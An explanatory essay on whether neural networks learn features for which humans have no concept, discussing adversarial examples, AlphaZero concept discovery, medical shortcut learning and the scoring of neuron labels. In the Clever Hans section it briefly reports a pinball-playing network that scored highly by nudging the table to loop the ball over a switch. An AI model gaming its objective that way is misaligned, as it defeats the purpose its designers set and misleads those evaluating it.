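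The definition uses two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number f(x) to each image x. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. An adversary then adds a small change δ to each image, chosen to make y·f(x + δ) as low as possible. The feature is robust if the average stays above zero, and non-robust if the adversary can destroy or reverse the agreement. A non-robust feature may still be very useful on unaltered images. "Has ears" is probably robust, because a slight change to the pixels won't remove a dog's ears.

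To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training photograph, for instance one of a dog, and chose a target class, for instance "cat". They changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "cat".
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat". To a person it is a dog with the wrong label.
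4. They trained a new network using only the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training. In a second version, every class had a fixed target, so every dog might be labelled "cat". Anything the network learned about the visible dog would then mislead it in the test, but it still got about 44% right.

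The new network must have learned a feature in the slight changes that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim this of every adversarial example, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built some from which a new network learns nothing useful.

People seem to respond to such changes a little. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the copy altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance. Human senses can therefore pick up some of the signal, but it is far too weak to outweigh a dog that is plainly visible in the picture.

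*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical article, considers whether people miss non-robust features because their eyesight is too weak or because they cannot grasp patterns of fine detail spread across a whole image. Amplification, which worked for unit A's grid, should help with weak eyesight. But the amplified features usually look like noise, with no shape that people would associate with a cat. For many of these features, the obstacle therefore seems to be conceptual as well as perceptual.

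A more recent explanation makes it less certain that the noise represents anything about cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, and an adversary can exploit this by nudging many unrelated features at once, each by a tiny amount δᵢ. If feature i overlaps with the "cat" direction by εᵢ, the "cat" response changes by the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ. Each product is negligible, but the sum may be large enough to change the network's answer.

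They tested this on small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. The more superposition a network had, the easier it was to fool. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only whether greater resistance goes with less superposition. A sparse autoencoder was better at rebuilding the activations of the more resistant versions, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. A strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as an ordinary image did.

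On this account, the altered image of a dog may contain small amounts of many other things that together trigger the network's "cat" response, rather than a faint trace of cat. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because these mixtures include parts that are useful for classifying ordinary photographs, but they did not test this. They also accept that adversarial examples may have other causes.

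*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a way to combine the two explanations. It argues that training a network to resist attacks makes it drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition. Part of the evidence comes from artificial data in which the researchers chose beforehand which features were robust, and the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. In real photographs, the robust features are not known in advance, so it is harder to tell how many of a network's non-robust features correspond to anything in the world.

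### Why a correct answer does not vindicate the cue

The relabelling experiment has the same problem as the carpet example, and here people cannot see the feature. The faint patterns correlate with cats throughout CIFAR-10, but they could still come from how people chose, shrank or compressed the pictures.

Medical networks have made this kind of mistake. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that had learned to recognize which institution an image came from instead of signs of the disease. Zech and colleagues found the same problem with pneumonia. The hospital can be a very good predictor of pneumonia if one hospital treats far more cases than another. The diagnoses are real and the test results confirm the network's answers, but the cue cannot help decide which of two patients in the same ward is ill.

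Whether a cue is acceptable depends on what the network is for. If the aim is only to show that X-rays reveal race, an exposure setting that differs between groups is a real signal, but in a network meant to detect disease, relying on the same setting could lead to a wrong diagnosis. People can't use patient records to tell these two cases apart, because the records contain the target but not the cue.

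A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. An MIT news story reposted on Everyday AI reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest "fairness gaps", meaning differences in how well they diagnose different groups. This correlation suggests that the models use demographics as a shortcut, but doesn't prove it. Sutariya and Petersen cite contrary evidence from Glocker and colleagues. In that work, networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded about as much about race as a network trained on everyday photographs, and differences in performance tended to disappear once the researchers controlled for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

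Changing a suspected cue gives better evidence that a network relies on it than a correlation does. Lotter adjusted for differences in image acquisition without using information about race, and this reduced a known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. Delavari and colleagues could similarly darken the ring around the optic disc in a photograph of a woman's eye and check whether the network's answer moves towards "male". So far they have shown that the ring differs between the sexes, but not that the network relies on it.

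Such experiments need a suspect. Researchers could ask about the hospital, the exposure or the ring because they already had concepts for them.

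## What evidence is there of features for which humans have no concept?

The clearest evidence comes from chess, because players can see every piece on the board. If the world's best players miss a strong move that a program finds, they may have misunderstood the position or not calculated far enough, but their eyesight is not the reason. When a network reads X-rays or retinal photographs better than doctors do, it is hard to tell whether the doctors lack a concept or the images contain signals too faint for the eye.

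In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains that chess is also suitable because researchers can tell whether a machine is superhuman, whom to teach, and whether those people have learned anything. Anyone who hopes to learn from a superhuman machine has to know all three, which is difficult in medicine because even good doctors disagree. In chess, ratings put people and machines on one scale, tournaments show who the best players are, and a teacher can quiz them on positions they have never seen.

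### What machines know and people don't

Kim pictures two overlapping circles. M is everything the machine represents, and H is everything people represent. The overlap contains what they share, such as the fact that a queen is worth more than a pawn. H − M ("H minus M") contains what only people represent, and M − H contains what only the machine represents.

People also lack some of each other's concepts. Kim's example is *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that is stronger than liking, weaker than love, never romantic and slow to grow. A foreigner can learn the concept, but only with a lot of background in Korean culture. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because machines don't share even basic facts of human life, such as having a family.

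Kim's example of M − H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished the commentators. Kim says that people can perhaps explain it in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. So they lack a concept they could use to decide when to play a similar move.

A blog post about a later talk, *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science* (2025), reports that Kim now uses "interpretability" to mean bringing knowledge from M into H, and "controllability" to mean bringing the machine's representations closer to human understanding.

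M − H includes more than features beyond human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues also count new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have. A player who knows everything about sacrifices and weak pawns may never have thought of using a sacrifice to exploit a weak pawn. That would be a gap in the player's knowledge, but it isn't obviously a missing concept.

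### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero shares many concepts with human players, although it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

They took definitions of human chess concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores for things like king safety. For each concept and each layer of the network, they looked for a weighted sum of the activations that predicted the concept's value in positions from human games. These sums predicted many concepts with high though imperfect accuracy. The accuracy was usually low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly.

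McGrath and colleagues also asked how much each type of piece contributed to the network's estimate of who was winning. After 128,000 training steps, the piece values were close to those beginners learn from books.

The human concepts fit the first half of the network better than the second. Accuracy in predicting the concepts typically stopped rising after the tenth of 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list. Late in training, Stockfish's score for material, the total value of a player's pieces, even became harder to predict from the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in the deeper layers of another chess network.

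McGrath and colleagues split the activity of AlphaZero's later layers into components and could not explain most of the components. An unexplained component could be a concept that people lack, but it could also be a familiar concept that nobody thought to test for, or a mixture with no meaning of its own. The researchers end their article by asking whether people can learn something new from the network, beyond finding human knowledge in it.

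### Searching for directions that people lack

Schut and colleagues, who include five of the same researchers, wanted to find ideas missing from the list of human concepts, so they started from the way AlphaZero chooses a move. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero ends up with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. They supposed that if it prefers a line for a reason, the network should represent that reason as a direction that responds more strongly to the preferred line than to the rejected ones.

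To find the direction, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T.

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations in one layer after t moves of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for a rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The condition requires v to respond at least as strongly to the preferred line at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's weights, and keeping it small makes most of the weights zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version needs an additional requirement, such as a minimum margin between the two sides. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it reliably.

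In a layer of only three neurons, for example, the preferred line might produce activations of (2, 5, 1) after one move and (3, 6, 1) after two, while the rejected line produces (2, 1, 4) and then (3, 2, 0). The direction (0, 1, 0) separates the lines because the second neuron is more active in the preferred line at both steps. The first neuron is equally active in both lines, and the third is more active in the preferred line only after two moves.

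Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, so the researchers reversed the inequality for these. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, because a direction that passes many comparisons is less likely to reflect a coincidence in one of them.

Schut and colleagues use the word "concept" loosely, for every direction they find this way. A direction could satisfy the formula for one position and be useless everywhere else, so they filtered the candidates twice.

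The first filter was teachability, or whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the candidate. For each candidate, they collected other positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest version that agreed with the final version's first choice of move in less than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

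With the surviving candidate directions, a student network could learn from a small set of positions what would otherwise have taken it between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Both networks answered without search in this test, so the student could apply what it had learned without calculating variations. This is evidence that the directions hold more than the results of AlphaZero's computing power.

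A student trained on a candidate's positions did better on new positions of that kind than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But it also did better than the other student on random positions. The chosen positions therefore seem to be good teaching material in general, and some of the improvement may have had little to do with the candidate.

### What the novelty score measures

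The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and positions from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, and recorded the activations. From each set they extracted a list of basic directions, out of which one can rebuild the activations in that set. They then tried to rebuild each candidate v from k directions of each list. The novelty score is

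(error using k human-game directions) − (error using k AlphaZero-game directions),

where the error is the squared distance between v and the best reconstruction of it. They kept a candidate only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed a further 27.1%, so of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

A related measurement had told them where to look. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to account for all of them. Using 17,184 positions, Schut and colleagues found these ranks:

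| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input to the network | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the end of the network's main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, which helps choose the move | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19 of AlphaZero, activations from its own games span about 5% more independent directions (a higher rank) than activations from human games. The ranks at the input are almost equal, so the positions themselves are no more varied. Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, but only a loose one, because an independent direction need not correspond to a useful idea.

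A more basic limitation of the novelty score is that it measures how AlphaZero represents human games, and grandmasters know many things that rarely appear in their games. If every grandmaster understood a certain kind of sacrifice but thought it was unsound, hardly anyone would play it, so AlphaZero's version of it would get a high novelty score. Conversely, a pattern that often arises in human games would get a low novelty score even if no player had ever noticed it.

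Schut and colleagues chose the measure because they thought the alternative was too subjective. Almost any advanced idea in chess is related to a familiar one, and a judge who reads a description will recognise the familiar part. To make novelty more likely, they looked for candidates in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points in Elo, the usual chess rating system, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. If only the stronger version has an idea, AlphaZero must have learned it late. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) has since extended the comparison of preferred and rejected lines to sparse autoencoders.

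### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied the surviving ideas. Each studied three or four, and no two studied the same ones. They first solved four puzzles for each idea by finding the best continuation in a position. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but no explanation and no indication of which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same ideas.

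| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, that player solved one more puzzle than before, and the third player solved two more.

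Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises in ten changes would happen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than a gain of seven standard errors would be.

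Kim finds the result remarkable because these players already know so much. Kim says their coaches can spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching them one new thing.

But the trial had no control group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or that studied solutions to unrelated puzzles in between. The second set of puzzles could have been slightly easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters could also have learned something much more general than the ideas. For example, they might have started to distrust natural moves after seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero avoids them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but suspect that it matters less for players who routinely search for unobvious moves. They describe the trial as a proof of concept.

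In this trial, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That standard is reasonable when the machine is much stronger than the player, but it can penalise a move that is just as good. For example, many players regard two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening as equally good. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network four times, one of the resulting networks gave the first reply a probability of 92.8% and another gave it only 5.5%. These probabilities are from before any search, whereas the puzzles used moves that AlphaZero chose after searching, so the problem is probably smaller in the trial.

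### One idea that a grandmaster learned and one that was not learned

Schut and colleagues give the most detail about an idea taught to a grandmaster who solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles, White must decide where to put a bishop early in the game. The grandmaster placed it on the square e3, a natural choice that brings a new piece into play and helps control the centre.

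AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The black pawn is now on h6, where it leaves Black's king more exposed, so the detour is less wasteful than it looks. A few moves later White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. Players normally sacrifice a queen only for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero carries on developing its pieces. White stands better in the final position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

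In another puzzle for the same idea, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn close to White's king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the plan of advancing the pawn was "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles involve using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the idea fully, and that it is not obvious why these positions should form a single concept. The grandmaster's improvement does not show that they do, since a player can solve both puzzles without seeing any connection between them.

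The preprint also describes an idea that the players did not learn. In these puzzles, according to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero gives space, or control over more of the board, priority over material. Club players already know both concepts and could easily remember the rule "prefer space to material", but they would also need to know when to follow it, because in most positions a player who gives away pieces for space will lose. Perhaps AlphaZero can recognise the exceptions in a way that people cannot. However, the players saw only four examples, without any commentary, and might have learned the idea from a coach with more time.

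### Are these new concepts or new priorities?

A sceptical chess player could say that AlphaZero has the same concepts here as a grandmaster and gives them different weights. Provoking a weakness, sacrificing a queen and fighting for space are all in the textbooks.

Schut and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, writing that the ideas often combine and apply familiar concepts in ways that depart from human principles. They suspect that people and AlphaZero differ in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position, how much weight they give each one, and how they combine them. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Kim mentions that beginners learn to move each piece only once in the opening, a rule that AlphaZero doesn't follow. The difference may also arise because AlphaZero is trained to play the best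 move, while people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time.

However, a new combination of old concepts can itself be a concept. A fork in chess, in which one piece attacks two others at once, combines only things a beginner knows, such as pieces, attacks and the number two. It is still a concept in its own right because players spot forks at a glance, plan for them and warn each other about them, and someone who knew only the component concepts would play worse.

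Schut and colleagues also say that any description of a new idea will make it sound like an old one, because the words already have meanings. They think a truly new concept may need a new term, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should coin such terms.

Different weights can also amount to a missing concept if there are enough of them and they follow no pattern. Unit B on the black-and-white grid only added up squares that anybody could see, yet no human concept matched the total. AlphaZero's judgement of when space is worth more than a bishop could similarly combine dozens of familiar considerations, or it could be a short rule that a good coach will write down one day. The grandmaster trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it tested only whether players chose AlphaZero's moves. There is good evidence that AlphaZero uses familiar ideas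 in ways that surprise world champions, but much weaker evidence that any one of the 13 directions is a single concept that people lacked.

### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Since the AlphaZero work, researchers have begun to look for new knowledge inside models trained on scientific data. One such model is Pleiades, which the AI neuroscience company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, describes an attempt to find out how the classifier does this.

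Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected methylation to be the main signal. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and traced which features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length.

The researchers then tried to detect Alzheimer's without Pleiades. They calculated seven simple statistics about fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 measurements per person. From these they selected 11 that were consistently informative in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. A simple formula using the 11 measurements had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Similar formulas based on methylation, or on which types of cell the DNA came from,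 scored about 0.55. A formula combining all three kinds of data reached 0.84. It did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

The test included only 25 people, so these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation (0.29 to 0.79). Goodfire also warns that fragment length could be predictive because of how the researchers collected the data rather than because of the disease. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page nevertheless calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

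If the finding holds up, it will be a new use of an old concept. Biologists can measure the length of a DNA fragment and know why certain lengths are common. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumours, but nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. Similarly, ophthalmologists had never counted the branches of blood vessels in men's and women's eyes. In both cases, the network drew attention to something people could already measure and understand.

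The method is also more likely to produce findings of this kind. The researchers recognised the nine features because the features correlated with a quantity that biologists had already named, and they could build the simple formula because they knew how to calculate that quantity. They could not have built it if the features had matched no known quantity. The features differ in how they respond to length, which Goodfire takes as a sign that Pleiades may encode length in a more complicated way.

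## Why is a feature without a human concept hard to verify?

Checking a feature usually requires a label for what it responds to, judges who can apply that label to new inputs, and an independent record that shows whether the feature's activity matches the facts. Goodfire's researchers could test their finding about Alzheimer's disease because the nine features tracked DNA fragment length, which biologists know how to measure.

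If people have no concept for a feature, nobody can write a label for judges to apply. There are also no records to check the feature against, because people keep records of properties they already have concepts for. A hospital can look up a patient's sex or diagnosis, but not a property that no doctor has thought of.

A feature beyond human perception is easier to check if its target has a name. Ophthalmologists could not see any difference between men's and women's retinas, but patient records confirmed the networks' predictions of sex. A named target also helps when the cue is beyond human concepts. For example, we can see whether AlphaZero won a game without understanding its plan. But a unit in the middle of a language model usually has no named target. Its activation is one of many thousands of intermediate results, and there is no record of what it should be for a given text.

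### One score, three explanations

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 texts. Researchers try many labels, and the best one is "recipes". Judges find 100 recipes in the collection, and the unit fires on 40 of them.

| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Label applies | 40 | 60 |
| Label does not apply | 60 | 9,840 |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines several scores for such a label. Recall is the share of the unit's texts that the label catches, here 40 of 100, or 0.4. Precision is the share of the label's texts on which the unit fires, also 0.4. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.4 as well. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of texts where the label applies and the unit fires, divided by the number where at least one of these happens, which is 40/160, or 0.25. A random selection of 100 texts would include about one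 of the unit's texts, so "recipes" is clearly related to the unit, but it describes the unit poorly.

These numbers could come from noise around a known concept, in which case the unit is just a bad recipe detector. The network always responds the same way to the same text, so "noise" here means that irrelevant details determine which recipes the unit misses and which other texts activate it.

The unit could also mix two known concepts. For example, it might fire on 40 baking recipes and 60 knitting patterns. The label "recipes" would then wrongly predict that it fires on recipes for soups and stews, and would miss all the knitting patterns.

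Or the unit could detect a single property that people have no concept for. Some recipes, sermons and repair manuals might have this property, and 40 of the 100 texts that have it happen to be recipes.

All four numbers in the table are the same in each case, so no score calculated from them can distinguish the cases. A researcher who thought noise was ten times as likely as an unknown concept before seeing the table should still think so afterwards.

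A better label, "baking recipes or knitting patterns", would reveal the mixture, because it matches all 100 texts with no false positives. But until somebody thinks of knitting, the unit looks the same as a noisy unit or one whose feature is beyond human concepts.

### Green, grue and shiny tubes

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though the two rules imply different colors after t. When evidence fits more than one rule, philosophers call the problem underdetermination.

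Goodman concluded that people favour "green" over "grue" only because "green" is entrenched in their habits of classification. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped those habits. People notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors, so they have some reason to trust those similarities. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Cameron Buckner points out that Quine's reply does not rule out other groupings that work just as well. Neural networks do not share human evolutionary history, so they may find reliable patterns that seem as unnatural to people as grue.

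Recipes look alike to people, so judges notice the 40 recipes among the recipe unit's 100 texts and see the other 60 as mistakes. If the unit detects something else that all 100 texts share, the resemblance among recipes has led the judges to the wrong label.

Even a label that fits every example may be wrong. Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the part of a picture that activates a neuron with the regions that belong to each concept on a fixed list. Researchers used it to identify the concept "airplane" in a network trained to recognise scenes such as hangars and airfields. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, raises two objections. The right concept may not be on the list, in which case the method can only pick the best of what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a "bad lot". The network may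 also be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. A researcher could test this with pictures of shiny tubes that are not planes, but would first have to think of the shiny tube as a possible explanation.

### What an automatic score can show

Large networks have too many units for people to label by hand, so in 2023 OpenAI automated the job. GPT-4 read text excerpts together with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations. This method, called simulation scoring, scores the label by how well the predictions match the real activations.

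OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored the labels. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The scores could not show which neurons, if any, represented concepts that people have no words for. Some of the failures were clearly GPT-4's, since people wrote better labels and scores rose when GPT-4 revised its own after looking for counterexamples. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the labels GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates.

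Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests in 2024 that take less. In detection, a language model reads the label and predicts which excerpts activate the unit. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with certain words marked and decides whether the unit responds to those words. Together, the two scores can show what is wrong with a label. For example, according to *DECODE* (2026), a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label captures the general context but misses the specific words.

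A low score can also be an accident of the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a unit in a small language model that an automatic labeller labelled five times, each time from a new sample of the same collection of texts. All five labels were about formal or technical writing. One of them, "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction", had a simulation score of −0.316, meaning its predictions tended to be the wrong way round. Another, about technical questions on forums, scored 0.707. Detection scores for the same five labels ranged only from 0.50 to 0.65. For another unit, five nearly identical labels about algebraic equations had simulation scores covering almost the whole scale.

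A label can also score low because the unit it describes responds to several concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts the texts that activate a unit into five clusters and labels each cluster separately. OpenAI had tagged one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but its clusters included quantities, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an". For a selection of neurons in that model, the best of the five labels had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels.

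This comparison favours the new method, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. The five correct labels scored 0.65 on average, about the same as OpenAI's. When the researchers gave neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five also scored 0.65. The best of five correct labels scored 0.85, and that gap is good evidence that the best labels describe something real. But the method can only find concepts that a language model can put into words, as its developers acknowledge.

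A low score therefore shows that one label, tested in one way, predicts the unit's activity poorly. If many good labellers fail with many samples, the unit is less likely to represent a simple, familiar concept. It could still reflect noise, an unusual mixture of concepts, or a concept that humans don't have.

High scores can also be misleading. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by making correct labels worse. They either removed a label from a random half of the inputs it applied to, or added it to enough random inputs to double the number. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including F1, IoU and ordinary correlation. Recall failed because it does not penalise a label for being too broad. If a neuron fires only on cats and dogs, "animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet".

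The choice of test inputs can hide the same error. OpenAI combined random excerpts with many of those that activated a neuron most, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation no longer passed when they sampled inputs in this way. Suppose researchers test the recipe unit's label on 50 texts that make the unit fire and 50 that do not. On average, the label will apply to 20 of the first group and 0.3 of the second, so its precision will appear to be over 98%, although it is 40% in the full collection. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the label gets right, is also misleading when a unit fires rarely. "Recipes" is right for about 98.8% of the 10,000 texts, but a label that never applied to any text would be right for about 99%.

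The scoring model may do well without the label by using patterns in the test data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines these patterns, and one of its controls is a model trained with the label left blank.

A good label also doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models, especially when the models were large. The units in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few words, which makes them easy to label. Such a label can be accurate and still mostly describe the input text rather than what the network does with it.

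### When a good label covers too little

A label can agree with a network on every natural input and still miss most of the inputs the network treats as the same. Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues showed this in 2023 with *model metamers*. The term comes from colour vision research, where metamers are colours that look identical but consist of different wavelengths of light.

MIT News' *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* describes an experiment that started with natural pictures and sounds, such as a photograph of a bear. For each one, the researchers used a neural network to generate another input that produced the same kind of response inside the network. Most of the generated pictures looked like random pixels, the sounds were like noise, and people usually could not tell what they were supposed to be.

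The label "bear" might get a perfect score if judges tested it on ordinary photographs, because such collections contain no pictures like these. "Bear" and "bear or this sort of static" apply to the same photographs in the test, much as "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald found so far. The difference matters only if the network receives unusual inputs, either by accident or because somebody designs them.

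Like people, other networks could not recognise one network's metamers. McDermott concludes that each model has its own way of treating different inputs as the same. This makes it less likely that the static has a real bear-like property that people cannot recognise, since a second network trained to recognise bears would have had a fair chance of finding it too. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool several networks into the same mistake, which is one reason to think that some of them contain real patterns.

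Training on slightly altered images made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than the originals. Feather says the researchers do not know why.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Machine learning researchers use the name for networks that do well in tests by relying on spurious features. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an example in a network that played a pinball video game better than people. It hardly needed the flippers, because it moved the ball near a high-scoring switch and then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. On a real machine, so much nudging would probably end the player's turn.

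Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the opposite case. Boge doubts that networks have concepts in the full sense, because they often lack the connections that people make between one concept and another. But part of a network can do the same work as a concept in some tasks and fail to do so in others. Boge calls this a functional concept proxy. The Actually Smart Hans problem arises when a network develops such proxies for features that are

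- not obvious to people, or even impossible for them to grasp
- present throughout large and complex sets of data
- very useful for scientific prediction and discovery.

If a network relied on features that match no human concept, researchers would lack the concepts they need to understand why it succeeds. They would also be unable to build their own theories to explain the same results. Scientific predictions could keep improving while researchers' understanding fell behind.

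Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the movement of a pendulum, and made it compress what it learned into three units. One unit matched the damping constant, which describes how quickly the swing dies away. Another matched the spring constant, which describes how strongly the pendulum returns to the middle. The third hardly responded. SciNet seemed to have rediscovered the quantities that physicists use. But Boge points out that the researchers recognised them easily only because they already knew which variables to plot the units against.

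Suppose one unit had stored b + k and the other b − k, where b is the damping constant and k is the spring constant. Adding the units gives 2b and subtracting them gives 2k, so they would contain the same information as separate units for b and k. The network could predict the pendulum equally well, but neither unit would match b or k in a plot. A physicist could untangle this simple mixture, but it would be much harder with many units, more complicated mixtures and no known quantities to look for.

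A model that relies on a trick (a Clever Hans) and one that has made a real discovery (an Actually Smart Hans) can both score well on tests without anyone knowing what cue they use. To check for a trick, an investigator must first suspect a particular cue, as with the medical images. Someone who suspects that the horse is reading its trainer can test this by removing the trainer from the room. Researchers who have no concept for the feature may dismiss a real discovery as a trick, or trust a trick that happens to work in every dataset they have.

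### When "alien concept" becomes an excuse

Any unit that nobody can explain could, in principle, represent a concept that people lack. Because this explanation fits every possible result, no result supports it. For example, there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 texts from 10,000, and someone could attribute any of them to an alien concept, including selections made at random. Some rule always fits, even if it is only "the texts on this list".

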